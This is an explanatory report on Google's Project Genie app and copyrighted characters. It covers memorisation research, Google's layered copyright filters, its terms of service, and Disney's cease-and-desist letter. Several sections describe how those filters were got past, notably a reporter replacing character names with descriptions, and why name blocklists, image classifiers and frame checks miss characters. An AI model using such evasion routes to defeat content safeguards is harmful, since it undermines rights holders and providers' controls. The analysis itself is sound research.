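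The prompts without names also contained strong hints. One description of Wonder Woman mentioned a tiara, a lasso and her "Amazonian heritage", although it gave her golden hair. The 27–28% is therefore a poor guide to how often someone who wants an original heroine will get Wonder Woman by accident.

Well-known subjects appeared about 1.7 times as often as less well-known ones. This difference would make sense if models learn characters through repetition, which would also make Mario easy to learn. But the detector was probably better at recognising famous characters, so Hoag and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the difference.

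Neither study tested Project Genie. The 2026 study included three Google image models (Nano Banana, Imagen 3 and Imagen 4), and each produced recognisable material for more than 10% of the prompts. It did not include Nano Banana Pro, which draws the app's previews. The results make it unsurprising that Pro could draw Sora from a description, but they do not show how often it would succeed.

### Copied pictures and copied movements

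Video models can also memorise how things move, which matters for the paraglider. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) distinguishes between reproducing a video's content and reproducing its motion. The researchers collected 500 prompts likely to trigger copying and extracted training material from several video models. Because they chose the prompts for this purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary users would see copying.

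*VMDT* (2025) found much less copying in the text-to-video models it covered. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the similarity between generated frames and training material was about 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for image models. The researchers concluded that the video models did not appear to memorise their training videos verbatim.

That finding is compatible with a recognisable Mario, because a model can draw him from a new angle, in a castle that Nintendo never made, without closely matching any training frame. Low similarity to individual frames is evidence against copied footage, but it does not rule out a copied character. Watermarks are a simpler example. VideoFusion put them in some of the clips that He and colleagues generated, presumably because many of its training videos had them.

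*VidLeaks* (2026) is more relevant to the glider. The study gave a text-to-video model the same prompt several times and measured how differently the scene developed each time. The differences were smaller for videos that had been in the training data. The paper argues that such models do not learn exact paths of movement, so the useful sign of memorisation is whether a scene keeps developing in the same way. A jump that regularly turns into a glide would be such a sign.

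A similar test of Genie 3 would have to repeat the key presses as well as the prompt, since both affect what happens next. Researchers could start many sessions from the same picture of Link at the edge of a cliff, press the spacebar once and count how often a glider opened. They could repeat the test with an unfamiliar character in the same place. If Link opened a glider much more often than the other character, that would support Peters's explanation, although only Google could check whether the training data included *Breath of the Wild*.

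## What did Google's filters stop, and what did they let through?

A model that can draw Mario will draw him for anyone who asks, unless another part of the app blocks the request. Project Genie can block a request at three points. A prompt filter can refuse the text or uploaded picture before the user sees anything. An output filter can withhold the preview image after Nano Banana Pro has drawn it. After the user sees a preview and clicks "Next", the app can still refuse to generate the world or stop generating it partway through.

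Google's help page does not explain what the app checks at each point, so the best evidence is where Peters's requests failed.

| What Peters asked for | Preview image | World |
|---|---|---|
| *Kingdom Hearts*, with characters' names | None mentioned | Refused |
| *Kingdom Hearts*, with descriptions | Five lookalikes | Refused |
| *Super Mario 64*, at first | Not described | Generated |
| *Super Mario 64*, shortly before he published | Not described | Refused |
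| *Breath of the Wild* and *Metroid Prime* | Not described | Generated |

### Where the requests failed

Peters's first *Kingdom Hearts* prompt asked for "a world filled with Disney characters" and named Donald, Goofy, Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife. The app would not make it. The Verge mentions a preview image only for his second attempt, so the first probably failed at the prompt, but he would have seen the same result if a filter had withheld a finished preview. The word "Disney" alone might have been enough to cause the refusal, so the test doesn't show how the app would have treated a prompt that named only Cloud, who comes from Square Enix's *Final Fantasy VII*.

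When Peters replaced the names with descriptions, the app gave him a preview of five lookalikes. It blocked him only when he tried to enter the world, at what Kotaku called the world generation stage. This means that the app had either a second check or a stricter version of the first one. The later check may have been applied to the preview image, the descriptions or the first frames of the world.

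Copyright is the likely reason for both *Kingdom Hearts* refusals, but Peters did not quote a message for either, so this is not certain. His request for a teenager with a blade could instead have triggered the precautions to protect minors that the help page mentions. But removing the names got him further, which suggests that the names caused the first refusal. The simplest explanation for the second is that the app then recognised the characters in another way.

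Similar requests for Mario had different results within a few days. When the app stopped making *Super Mario 64* worlds, it cited the "interests of third-party content providers". Google almost certainly changed a filter rather than the model, because removing Mario from Genie 3 would probably have required retraining it. PC Gamer wrote that the model had stopped accepting prompts for the game, which would mean the refusal came at the prompt stage, but Peters's own wording doesn't specify when it came.

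He did not report any refusal for Zelda or Metroid, but he may not have tried them again. Creative Bloq wrote that Google seemed to have blocked some franchises since the launch, but its only example was the Mario message.

It isn't clear what prompted the change. Nintendo Life wondered whether Nintendo's lawyers were already in touch with Google, but it had no evidence. Peters had also asked Google about the Nintendo worlds before his article appeared, and his question alone may have prompted the change.

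### Google's answer about Nintendo

In his reply to Peters, product manager Diego Rivas called Project Genie "an experimental research prototype designed to follow prompts a user provides". He added that Google was monitoring closely and listening to feedback, as it does with all its experiments.

This explains why someone who asks for Mario might get him, but not why the app followed a prompt for Mario and didn't follow one for Donald Duck. Nintendo Life wrote that Peters had asked Google about this difference. But in his own article, Peters said only that he had asked why he could generate worlds with Nintendo characters, so Rivas may not have been asked about Disney. The most likely reason for the difference is the cease-and-desist letter Disney sent Google in December 2025, which Rivas's published reply does not mention.

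Rivas also told The Verge that Google was releasing the app partly to learn about uses it had not thought of. Google almost certainly expected people to try making worlds with Mario, since he is the most famous character in platform games.

Creative Bloq described Google's approach as rushing out an experiment and then removing things when people complain. The Mario refusal fits this, but the *Kingdom Hearts* refusals fit it less well because the app was already blocking those requests when Peters tested it for the launch.

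### Did the app have guardrails?

Several outlets reported that Project Genie had few or no filters for copyrighted material. ScreenHub wrote that the app "appears" to have no specific guardrails against the use of such material, then repeated the claim without "appears" later in the same article. Phillips wrote of a "telling lack of restrictions". Samaa TV reported only that Google had not specified any restrictions on copyrighted material, so Google could still have had filters it did not announce.

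Project Genie did have guardrails, contrary to the claim that it had none. Peters had described the refusals on launch day, before ScreenHub's article appeared. Nintendo Life called the app a plagiarism tool in its headline but still reported that it had guardrails.

The mistake is understandable, though, because on launch day the filters evidently covered Disney much better than Nintendo. Someone who tried Mario early enough would have found no restriction, but requests for Disney characters by name would have been blocked immediately. The clips of Shadow the Hedgehog suggest that Sega's characters were not fully covered either, although the people who made the clips could have got around a check on names by uploading a picture.

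Three Nintendo worlds and one Disney crossover are a very small sample for judging which characters the filters covered and at what stage.

### The same test in Gemini

Google's chatbot, Gemini, draws pictures with models from the same Nano Banana family that Project Genie uses for its previews. In January 2026 the entertainment news site Deadline asked it for Yoda, Iron Man, Elsa from *Frozen* and Winnie-the-Pooh, and got high-quality images of all four. By February, Gemini was refusing to draw some Disney characters.

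Haughton described his own tests of Gemini in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, written for WDW News Today, a site that covers Disney's parks. Gemini refused to draw Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana. It cited "concerns from third-party content providers" and told him to edit his prompt and try again. But it drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney parks.

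Haughton noticed that Gemini allowed classic characters and seemed stricter about brands Disney had bought, such as Marvel and Star Wars. But *Frozen* and *Moana*, which Disney made itself, don't fit that pattern, and neither does Bambi, a Disney character since 1942. Expired copyright can't explain what Gemini allowed either. The earliest versions of Mickey and Minnie, from 1928, are out of copyright in the United States, but Donald first appeared in 1934 and remains protected there until the end of 2029.

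The park setting may have mattered more than the choice of character. People take many photographs of Mickey at Disney parks, and a filter might treat a request for a holiday picture differently from a request for a cartoon. Haughton did not print his prompts or say whether he also asked for Elsa at a park. Testing every character in the same setting would have been a fairer comparison.

### One filter or several?

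The two refusal messages are very similar. Project Genie's referred to the "interests" of third-party content providers, and Gemini's to their "concerns". Two teams at Google are unlikely to have written such an odd phrase independently, so the products probably share some filtering software, or at least a set of prewritten messages.

A shared image model could explain this. If Nano Banana Pro has its own copyright filter, any product that uses it might refuse the same characters in nearly the same words. In that case, the Mario refusal may have come at the preview stage, before Genie 3 ran.

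But Gemini's and Project Genie's filters seem to have differed. Project Genie refused Peters's Disney prompt in the same month that Deadline got Elsa and Yoda from Gemini. In February, Gemini still drew Donald, one of the characters in that prompt. A filter on the image model alone would not explain why Project Genie showed Peters the *Kingdom Hearts* preview and then stopped him from entering the world.

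The best guess is therefore that Google's products share some filtering but apply it with different lists or degrees of strictness, and that Project Genie runs a further check before generating a world. This inference rests on two short messages and a handful of tests on different dates. Google could have changed the filters in both products between tests, as it evidently did with Mario.

Other companies combine filters in this way. Higgsfield's *Creator Hub*, the help site of a video-generation platform, explains that the platform checks prompts and uploaded pictures for protected characters, and that some of the models it offers then run a separate check that the platform cannot override. The same request can pass one filter and fail the other.

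Even companies that build on these models often can't tell why a request failed. Scenario is a platform that offers models from Google, OpenAI and others. Its help page, *Content Policy & Copyright*, warned in June 2026 that a blocked request might produce an error message, a copyright warning or no explanation. Scenario can't see the reasons for a particular refusal. Peters, who had only the app, was no better able to tell why a request failed.

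### Why filters miss some characters

The simplest prompt filter is a list of names. It runs quickly, takes little compute, and blocks prompts that contain "Donald Duck". But it misses characters that users describe without naming, as in Peters's second prompt. 404 Media found the same weakness in OpenAI's video app Sora, which blocked a request that named a Nintendo game but generated the game when the reporter reworded the request.

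Filtering by name can also block harmless prompts. The character names Link, Cloud and Shadow are ordinary English words, and Google's guide to the app tells users to describe the weather, so a simple blocklist containing "cloud" would refuse many prompts that only describe the sky. A language model that reads the whole prompt makes fewer of these mistakes because it can tell a cloud over a castle from Cloud with a sword. It can also recognise many characters from descriptions that don't name them. However, it still has to predict what the image model will draw, and a prompt for a stout plumber contains very little information about whether the result will be a copyrighted character.

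Uploaded pictures are even harder for a text filter to catch. If a user uploads a picture of Shadow the Hedgehog and types "a racetrack at night", the text doesn't mention the character. Scenario lists the prompt, the reference image and the combination of the two as possible reasons for a block. The combination matters because a drawing of a blue tunic and a prompt about a young hero with a glider may each be innocent, but together they fairly clearly suggest Link.

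An image classifier avoids some of these problems by checking the picture itself. It is an AI model that scores how closely the picture resembles a character such as Mario, and the app refuses any picture that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks crude likenesses of Mario that would otherwise get through, but it also blocks pictures of other men with moustaches.

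If 100 of 2,000 requested previews show a protected character, a classifier that catches 90% of them will stop 90 and miss 10. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 harmless previews, it will block 95 of them, so more than half of its refusals will be mistakes. These rates are made up and probably optimistic, since the detector in the Sony researchers' study was much less accurate.

Better classifiers would reduce both kinds of error, but people disagree about borderline figures, such as a plumber whose red cap has no M, so no threshold will suit everyone. A classifier also can't detect whether the user has permission, so it would give the same score to a Mario requested by a Nintendo artist and one requested by a stranger.

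### Why filters block harmless worlds

A copyright filter may explain why Bellan, the TechCrunch reporter, could not generate mermaids or an ice queen on launch day. Disney based *The Little Mermaid* on Hans Christian Andersen's 1837 story of the same name and loosely based *Frozen* on his 1844 story "The Snow Queen." An ice queen in a wintry castle is a fair description of *Frozen*'s Elsa, whom Gemini would not draw a few weeks later.

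If a copyright filter caused those refusals, it blocked an idea that Disney does not own. The refusals may still have prevented a copy, since Bellan's ice queen might well have come out as Elsa, just as a stout plumber might come out as Mario. But they would also have blocked every original ice queen the model could have drawn. Checking the picture after the model draws it would be more precise, but Google would have to pay to generate pictures that nobody sees.

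Users whose original work is blocked can usually only try again. Higgsfield tells them to rephrase the request in descriptive language, and Gemini's message to Haughton also suggested editing the prompt. Users get the same advice whether they want an original ice queen or Elsa, and it can help in either case.

### Worlds that change after the check

The preview is a single picture, and the roughly 1,440 frames of a one-minute session are generated only after the user clicks "Next". A character who looks generic in the preview can come to resemble Mario as he turns and runs. New characters can also appear, like the second Link in Peters's Zelda world. When it announced Genie 3, Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that open-ended, real-time generation brought new challenges for safety and responsibility.

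One of them is speed, since only 42 milliseconds are available for each frame. A check that takes longer either delays the picture, in an app whose controls are already slow, or runs a little behind it. If it runs behind, the user has already seen Mario by the time the session stops, and may have recorded him.

Checking more frames also produces more false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000. If it checks all 1,440 frames and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is 1 − 0.999^1440, or about 76%. Checking one frame a second reduces this to about 6%, but a character could then appear for almost a second between checks.

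Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice mistakes would come in clusters and affect fewer than 76% of sessions. A developer could also wait for several flagged frames in a row before stopping a session. That would prevent many false alarms, but a real Mario would stay on screen longer.

Google has not disclosed whether it checks frames during a session. Peters did not describe any world that stopped partway through because of a character. Google blocked the *Kingdom Hearts* world before he could enter it, when checking would have taken less computing power than during a session.

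A check at the start is less useful with Genie 4, because a user can begin with an empty castle and add a plumber by typing a new instruction half a minute later. Each new instruction is in effect another prompt and needs its own check. According to Google DeepMind's page on the model, Gemini interprets the prompts and plans what happens next, so a filter that checked only the user's words could miss a detail Gemini added. Google could also check Gemini's version, but the page does not specify which text its filters check.

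### What the app blocks now

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Project Genie since January. Peters looked back on the Nintendo worlds in his February column but did not report any new attempts. There is therefore no good public evidence on whether a subscriber in December 2026 can make Mario, Link or Sora with either Genie 3 or Genie 4. Google may have kept the January block on *Super Mario 64* and extended it to other games, but it has not published a list of the characters it refuses.

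In May 2026, Google suggested that users try a favourite comic book hero, but did not name one. Three months earlier, Gemini had refused to draw Spider-Man for Haughton. A user who took Google's suggestion literally might have got a refusal, a generic man in a cape or Spider-Man himself.

An October 2026 version of the help page gives examples of why a generation may fail: the user may have broken Google's policy on prohibited uses, too many people may be using the app, or the chosen location may be unsupported. It does not list copyright as a separate reason. Google asks users who are "getting blocked in unexpected ways" to send feedback, so it evidently expects some mistaken refusals.

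Google Labs, which hosts the app, says in its FAQ that it has added "multiple layers of protection" but has not eliminated the risks. The risks it mentions are inaccurate and inappropriate responses, and it is unclear whether these include copyrighted characters such as Mario. The FAQ also says that trained reviewers look at users' interactions, which Google keeps for up to 18 months, unless the user has turned off the history setting. Google could use these records to find and count characters that its filters missed.

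In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) says it manages risk with a similar combination of automated systems, human expertise and user feedback, and monitors products after release. This general description is consistent with what happened to Mario in January, but it does not show how well Project Genie's filters work.

The page on Genie 4 promises "strict safety guardrails" consistent with Google's policies for its other models. If those policies include Gemini's restrictions on Disney characters, Genie 4 would presumably block Elsa and Darth Vader too. But the page's account of responsibility does not mention copyright, and the testing it describes was meant to prevent "harmful or malicious content". A model could pass those tests and still generate Mario, because a scene of him in a castle is neither harmful nor malicious.

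People can report characters that get through by choosing "Report legal issue" in the app's menu. This leads to a general Google form where, according to the help page, Project Genie is under "Other".

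## What do Google's terms say, and whom do they make responsible?

Besides filtering what subscribers can make, Google restricts it through its terms, which put most of the responsibility for a world on the person who asked for it. The main rule on copyright is in Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, more than a year before Project Genie opened. The policy applies to every Google product that refers to it, and the app's help page does. Google had this general rule but none written for Project Genie or for characters, so ScreenHub was only partly right when it wrote soon after the launch that Google had not specifically outlined rules about generating infringing material.

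Google's general Terms of Service also apply, because Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* includes Labs.google, the site that hosts the app. In January, subscribers were using the app under the version introduced on 22 May 2024 (Google, 2024), which Google replaced on 30 July 2026 (Google, 2026). In its email about the change, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), Google told users outside the European Economic Area to expect new disclaimers about AI outputs. In the US version, though, the clauses on ownership, infringement and indemnity are essentially unchanged. Other countries have their own versions.

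If a subscriber makes a world with Link in it and posts a video of it on X, different rules apply to each step.

### Asking for Link

The policy prohibits generating or distributing content that "violates the rights of others, including privacy and intellectual property rights". The clause is easy to miss because it is sixth in a list of dangerous and illegal activities that begins with child sexual abuse and violent extremism, and its only example is using personal data or biometrics without consent.

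The clause bans violating somebody's rights, not using copyrighted characters as such, so whether the subscriber has broken it depends on whether the law allows his world. A Nintendo artist with the company's permission could make the same world without breaking the clause, and so could a user whose world qualified as fair use. The subscriber has to judge this for himself before he generates the world, even though copyright lawyers might disagree about the answer.

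The help page is more lenient. Google prohibits users there from "knowingly generating harmful, illegal, or inappropriate content". The page does not mention copyright, and its examples of precautions concern minors and uploaded photos of people. In the FAQ for its Labs site, Google is vaguer still and forbids knowingly generating "certain categories of content".

The word "knowingly" would help a subscriber who asked for a stout plumber and got Mario. It would help him less if he saw Mario in the preview image and still clicked "Next", because he would then know that the world would contain Mario. It is less clear whether the word would help someone who knows that the character is Link but believes that fan-made worlds are legal. Google does not explain whether "knowingly" means knowing that the character is there or knowing that its use is illegal.

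Neither the policy nor the Terms of Service contains the word "knowingly". The terms forbid using Google's services to violate anyone's legal rights. If additional terms for a particular service conflict with the Terms of Service, the additional terms apply, but an answer on a help page probably doesn't count as additional terms, so a user would be unwise to rely on it.

Google also asks people who upload content, such as a picture of Link, to make sure that they have "the necessary rights" to do so. Someone who uploads Nintendo's official artwork has clearly ignored this rule, regardless of what the app generates from it.

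If the app refuses the name "Link", the subscriber might describe a young hero in a blue tunic instead. The terms forbid bypassing Google's "protective measures" and adversarial prompting, which means wording a request to defeat a model's safeguards. The policy similarly bans getting round safety filters. But Gemini's refusal message to Haughton suggested editing the prompt, so Google could hardly object to rewording alone. Google would have a better case against someone who reworded the prompt to get the character the app had just refused, as Peters did with *Kingdom Hearts*, but it gives no example of this.

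The policy also says Google "may" make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Google added this language in December 2024. Its announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, described the rewrite as a simplification that introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. The announcement also mentioned journalistic uses, which the policy does not list.

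Many people who make a Zelda world could call it artistic, but Google decides whether to grant an exception, and its policy does not explain how to ask for one. An exception would also excuse the user only from Google's own rule, because Google cannot give permission on Nintendo's behalf.

### Keeping the video

After the session, the subscriber downloads his video. Under the terms, Google "won't claim ownership" of original content that users generate. This gives up Google's own claim but doesn't promise that the subscriber owns the video, and Google can't give him rights in Link that it never had. Users keep whatever intellectual property rights they have in their content, which in this case might be very few.

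The user in turn gives Google a worldwide, royalty-free licence to his content for as long as intellectual property rights protect it. Google may store, copy and modify the content, use it to improve its services and develop new ones, and show it publicly if the user has made it visible to others. It may also use publicly shared content to promote its services. The licence would matter to a subscriber who had invented his own hero, but it gives Google very little in the case of Link, because a user can't license a character that belongs to Nintendo. The subscriber's permission would therefore not be enough for Google to use the Link video in an advertisement.

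Even with history turned off, Google saves a session with the user's account for up to 72 hours. Before its reviewers see a session, Google disconnects it from the user's account, according to Google's *Privacy Notice* for the Labs site, so a reviewer could see Link without being able to tell who had asked for him. Deleting the history does not delete material that reviewers have already seen.

### Posting it on X

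The policy covers "distributing" content as well as generating it, so posting the video can itself be a violation. Google's rules apply to the subscriber even though X is another company's site, and X's own rules apply too. If he posted the video on YouTube instead, YouTube's separate terms would apply, even though Google owns YouTube.

He must not try to deceive people by claiming that a human alone made the video. Labelling it as AI-generated satisfies that rule but doesn't affect whether he may use Link. Google gave more direct advice on publishing in its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which told users to "use discretion" before publishing what its AI services produced. Those terms stopped applying to ordinary users in May 2024, and the general terms that replaced them have no such sentence.

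The post is also where a rights holder is most likely to find the subscriber. TechRadar's *Nintendo jumps on AI images of Mario shared on X* reports that in 2024 Tracer, a company that looks for infringements on Nintendo's behalf, sent takedown notices to dozens of X users over pictures of Mario. The users had made them with Grok-2, the AI model available on X. A takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, asks a website to remove infringing material. Nintendo could use one to have the subscriber's video removed from X without involving Google.

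### Complaining to Google

Nintendo could also complain to Google about the world itself, and the app has two menu options for reporting a result. "Flag output" is for offensive results. It appears when a user opens a project and hovers over a clip, so it is of little use to a company that has only seen the video on X. "Report legal issue" is the better option for a rights holder because it leads to Google's general legal form.

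In its Terms of Service, Google invites anyone who believes someone is infringing their rights to send a notice, and promises to take "appropriate action". It reserves the right to remove infringing content, and it suspends or closes the accounts of repeat copyright infringers. But it can remove only content on its own services, such as a world in the app's gallery. The copy on X would stay up, and the next subscriber could still ask for Link unless Google also changed a filter.

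Nintendo could not sue Google merely for failing to enforce these rules. The terms expressly create no legal rights for outsiders, so Nintendo would have to rely on copyright law, which a later section covers.

### What could happen to the subscriber's account

Google can enforce its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* without waiting for a complaint. According to its help page on the policy, automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse. The help page lists examples such as fraud, attempts to get round safety protections and the use of someone's image without consent. It doesn't list copyright, but infringement could fall under the example that covers attempts to break the law generally.

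If Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product, by email, or both. After repeated violations, Google may restrict the user's use of its AI products or of their whole Google Account. For many people, restrictions on the whole account would be far worse than losing Project Genie, because the account also holds their email and photos. A user who thinks Google has made a mistake can appeal through a link in the notice.

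The help page and the Labs FAQ both mention repeated violations, which suggests that one Link world would not lose anybody their account. The Terms of Service are stricter on paper. They allow Google to suspend a user who breaks the terms "materially or repeatedly", so one serious breach could be enough. Google may also suspend a user whose conduct creates liability for Google or a third party. It promises advance notice and a chance to fix the problem when reasonably possible, but it may skip both if waiting would cause harm or liability. It also keeps the right to act later, so a user who heard nothing about a Link world in January can't take that as permission.

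### Who pays if Nintendo sues?

Google offers its services "as is" and disclaims any implied warranty of non-infringement, so it does not promise that users can lawfully use what the app generates. This applies whether a user typed "Link" or asked only for a stout plumber and got Mario.

Under the terms, Google is liable to users only if it breaches them, so a user who got an infringing character would probably have no claim under the contract. If the user did have one, Google's liability would be limited to the greater of $200 and the fees the user had paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. A year of Ultra at $200 a month costs $2,400, but the plan includes other products, and the terms don't specify how much of the price counts towards Project Genie. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also doesn't reduce what Nintendo could claim from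 the subscriber or from Google, because it governs only claims between Google and its users.

Google's terms require business users to indemnify Google, which means covering its losses from lawsuits that arise from their unlawful use of a service or their breach of the terms. Consumers do not have to do this, so if Nintendo sued Google over the Link world, Google could not use the indemnity clause to recover its losses from our subscriber.

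A consumer can easily become a business user under Google's terms. Google defines a consumer as an individual who uses its services for personal, non-commercial purposes outside his trade or profession, and everyone else is a business user. An Ultra subscriber can therefore be a business user even though Project Genie was not part of the business version of Ultra. A streamer who earns money from videos of his worlds is probably a business user, as is a game designer who tries out an idea for work. Under a literal reading of the definition, a reporter who tests the app for an article is also a business user.

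Google promises to protect some customers against copyright claims. *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) announced two indemnities for customers of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to businesses. One covers claims that Google's use of training data infringed copyright. The other covers claims about what the models generate, provided the customer did not set out to infringe.

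Suggs and Venables were addressing business customers, and the promises they announced are in the contracts for Google Cloud and Workspace, Google's office software. The consumer terms contain nothing similar, although some of the announcement sounds broad enough to include Project Genie. The training indemnity, for instance, extends to "all our services".

The indemnity for generated material applies only to listed services. The list that Google Cloud (2026) published on 20 January, nine days before the launch, included the Gemini, Imagen and Veo models when customers used them through its business platform. Neither that list nor the one of 22 April (Google Cloud, 2026), which has since been replaced, included Genie or the Labs site. Both lists covered only "generally available" versions of models, and Google still calls Project Genie an early research prototype.

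The April list predates Genie 4, which developers use under separate terms. Even if Google later extended the indemnity to developers, that would not protect people using the consumer app. The exclusion for intentional infringement would also be a problem for anyone who had typed Link's name. Google has not promised to cover even users who got Mario without asking for him, who have the best case for protection.

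### Has Google acted against anyone?

Google is not known to have warned, restricted or suspended any user over a copyrighted character in Project Genie. GTA BOOM reported that videos resembling *Grand Theft Auto* disappeared from X after apparent copyright claims by Take-Two, and ScreenHub reported that copyright holders were removing some clips. Those would be rights holders' actions against posts rather than account restrictions by Google. But Google sends its notices privately, so the public would probably hear about a restriction only if the user mentioned it.

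Peters is the closest real counterpart to our subscriber. He said on social media that he had been able to "generate a bunch of Nintendo-inspired games", as Nintendo Life noted. Google knew what he had made, and in the reply that The Verge published, Rivas did not accuse him of breaking any rule. But Google's treatment of a journalist is a poor guide to how it would treat an ordinary subscriber.

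## What have rights holders said and done?

Google's terms give third parties no rights, so a company that finds its character in a Project Genie world has to raise the objection itself. Disney pressed Google hard over AI and Disney's characters seven weeks before the app opened. Take-Two's executives commented on Project Genie, but they talked about competition. The table shows what each statement or action was about.

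| Date | Who | What they said or did | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Nintendo | Promised to act against infringement with or without AI | AI in general |
| 10 December 2025 | Disney | Sent Google a cease-and-desist letter | Google's other AI tools |
| December 2025 | Disney | Had AI videos removed from YouTube | Google's other AI tools |
| February 2026 | Take-Two | Welcomed the technology and played down the threat | Project Genie |
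| Early 2026 | Take-Two | Apparently had clips removed from X | Project Genie |
| 20 February 2026 | Motion Picture Association | Sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter | Another company's AI tool |
| November 2026 | Disney | Announced custom AI models with Adobe | AI in general |

### Disney's letter to Google

On 10 December 2025, David Singer of the law firm Jenner & Block sent Google a cease-and-desist letter on Disney's behalf. He accused Google of infringing Disney's copyrights on a "massive scale" and demanded that it stop. Ticong (2025), in *Disney Sends Cease-and-Desist to Google Over AI Copyright Claims*, called the letter a "filing", but Disney had not filed anything with a court.

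Disney's letter named the image and video models Veo, Imagen and Nano Banana, as well as Gemini and YouTube, according to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*, but 9to5Google's *Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist over AI* states that it did not specify Nano Banana. TheWrap is probably right, since Lang, writing for the animation site Cartoon Brew, also lists the model, and 9to5Google was working from other outlets' reports. Whether the letter named Nano Banana matters here because a later model in that family, Nano Banana Pro, generates Project Genie's preview images. None of the three accounts mentions Genie, which only Google's chosen testers could use at the time.

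Disney objected to Google's copying of its films to train the models and to the pictures the models produced. It attached examples of the pictures and cited characters from *Frozen*, *The Lion King*, *Moana*, *Star Wars* and many other films.

Disney's lawyers compared Google's services to a "virtual vending machine" that supplies Disney's characters on demand, with Google stocking the machine and the user only pressing a button. Diego Rivas gave the user a larger role when he told The Verge in January that Project Genie was designed to follow users' prompts. The comparison fits well when somebody types "Elsa" into Gemini. It fits a Project Genie session slightly less well because the user, who still doesn't draw Elsa, also decides where she walks.

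Disney also complained in the letter that some pictures carried the Gemini logo, which it said could falsely imply a relationship with Google. But the logo also identifies the pictures as AI-generated. Removing it would avoid implying a partnership, but more people might then mistake the pictures for Disney's own work.

Disney's evidence included pictures from the "figurine" trend of 2025, in which people used Google's image model to turn photos and characters into pictures of collectible toys. Ticong reports that Disney accused Google of promoting the trend and supplying prompts for it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had joined in, and Disney argued that this encouraged more infringement, according to 9to5Google. Encouraging infringement is a more serious accusation than failing to block a request, because it would make Google a participant. Google later suggested that Project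 Genie users try a comic book hero, which was milder because it did not name one.

### What Disney demanded

Disney told Google to stop copying, displaying, performing and distributing its characters, and to stop making derivative works of them. It wanted safeguards to ensure "no further outputs" infringed its works. It also asked Google to identify the Disney works it had used in training and to stop using them.

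Every filter misses some protected pictures, so Google could fully meet the demand about outputs only by also blocking a great many harmless ones.

Ticong reports that Disney's demands covered "any AI service or platform" and any products connected to Google's AI services. Read literally, that wording includes Project Genie, although Disney wrote the letter before the app opened to the public.

In the letter, Disney accused Google of having "refused to implement any technological measures" against infringement, even though its competitors used them. "Refused" suggests that Disney had asked for such measures and Google had said no. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, put it less strongly, telling CNBC that the companies had been talking and "didn't really make any progress", so Disney felt it had no choice. Deadline's test in January supports Disney's claim that Google lacked such measures,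 since Gemini was still drawing Elsa and Yoda a month after the letter.

Disney announced its licence to OpenAI the day after it sent the letter. HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist* concludes that Disney's strategy was to partner with a favoured AI company and enforce its copyrights against the others. The timing fits, because a licence to generate Elsa is worth less if Google lets people generate her without one. But Disney said it had been complaining to Google for months, so the OpenAI deal was probably not the only reason for the letter.

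### Google's answer

Google's reply was friendly but did not address the pictures. Google described a "longstanding and mutually beneficial relationship" with Disney and promised to keep talking. It also said that it trains its AI on public data from the open web and gives copyright holders control through its Google-Extended and Content ID tools, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement*.

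Google-Extended is a setting that lets website owners keep their pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models. Disney can use it on its own sites but not on a fan blog, toy shop site or newspaper site that shows stills from *Frozen*. The setting also doesn't change what a finished model has already learned.

Content ID compares videos uploaded to YouTube with reference files that copyright owners supply, and lets the owner block a match or earn money from it. It works well for a stolen copy of *Frozen*, but a new Veo video of Elsa might not match any frame of the film, just as a generated Mario rarely matches a frame of a Nintendo game. Content ID also has no effect on a picture that Gemini shows to one user, because it only checks videos uploaded to YouTube.

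Google did have copyright tools, so Disney was wrong if it meant that Google had none. But neither of the tools Google named would stop a model from drawing a Disney character, which was Disney's complaint.

Disney and Google had a business relationship that gave both companies a reason to stay out of court. YouTube TV, Google's television service, carries Disney's channels, and 9to5Google notes that the companies had settled a dispute over the fees about a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that Iger told CNBC "the ball is in their court". He also said that Character.AI, a chatbot company that had received a similar letter, had soon corrected the problem, so he may have hoped that Google would do the same.

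### Disney and Google since December 2025

Google first acted on YouTube, where by Friday 12 December it had removed dozens of AI-generated videos of Deadpool, Moana, Mickey Mouse and other Disney characters, according to Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube*. Gülen (2025) reported in *Google wipes Disney AI videos from YouTube following legal threat* that people had made many of them with Veo, and that visitors now saw a notice that the video was unavailable "due to a copyright claim by Disney".

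This was the easiest demand to meet because YouTube already removes videos after copyright claims every day. But deleting a video of Deadpool does not change Veo, so a user could have asked for another one the same day. Gemini's refusals of Disney characters, which Android Authority reported in February 2026, went further because they blocked some pictures before they were made, although Haughton soon found gaps in them.

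Google is not known to have met the demand to identify the Disney works in its training data. When Rivas described Genie 3's data to The Verge seven weeks after the letter, he said only that most of it was publicly available.

By September 2026 Google was apparently trying to buy permission to use studios' characters. MediaPost's *Google's AI Needs*, a commentary that relies on a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes many introductory meetings between Google and Hollywood studios. It says Google could pay a studio such as Disney about $40 million for the right to generate AI content with a single character. At that price, the roughly 200 characters in Disney's licence to OpenAI would cost about $8 billion.

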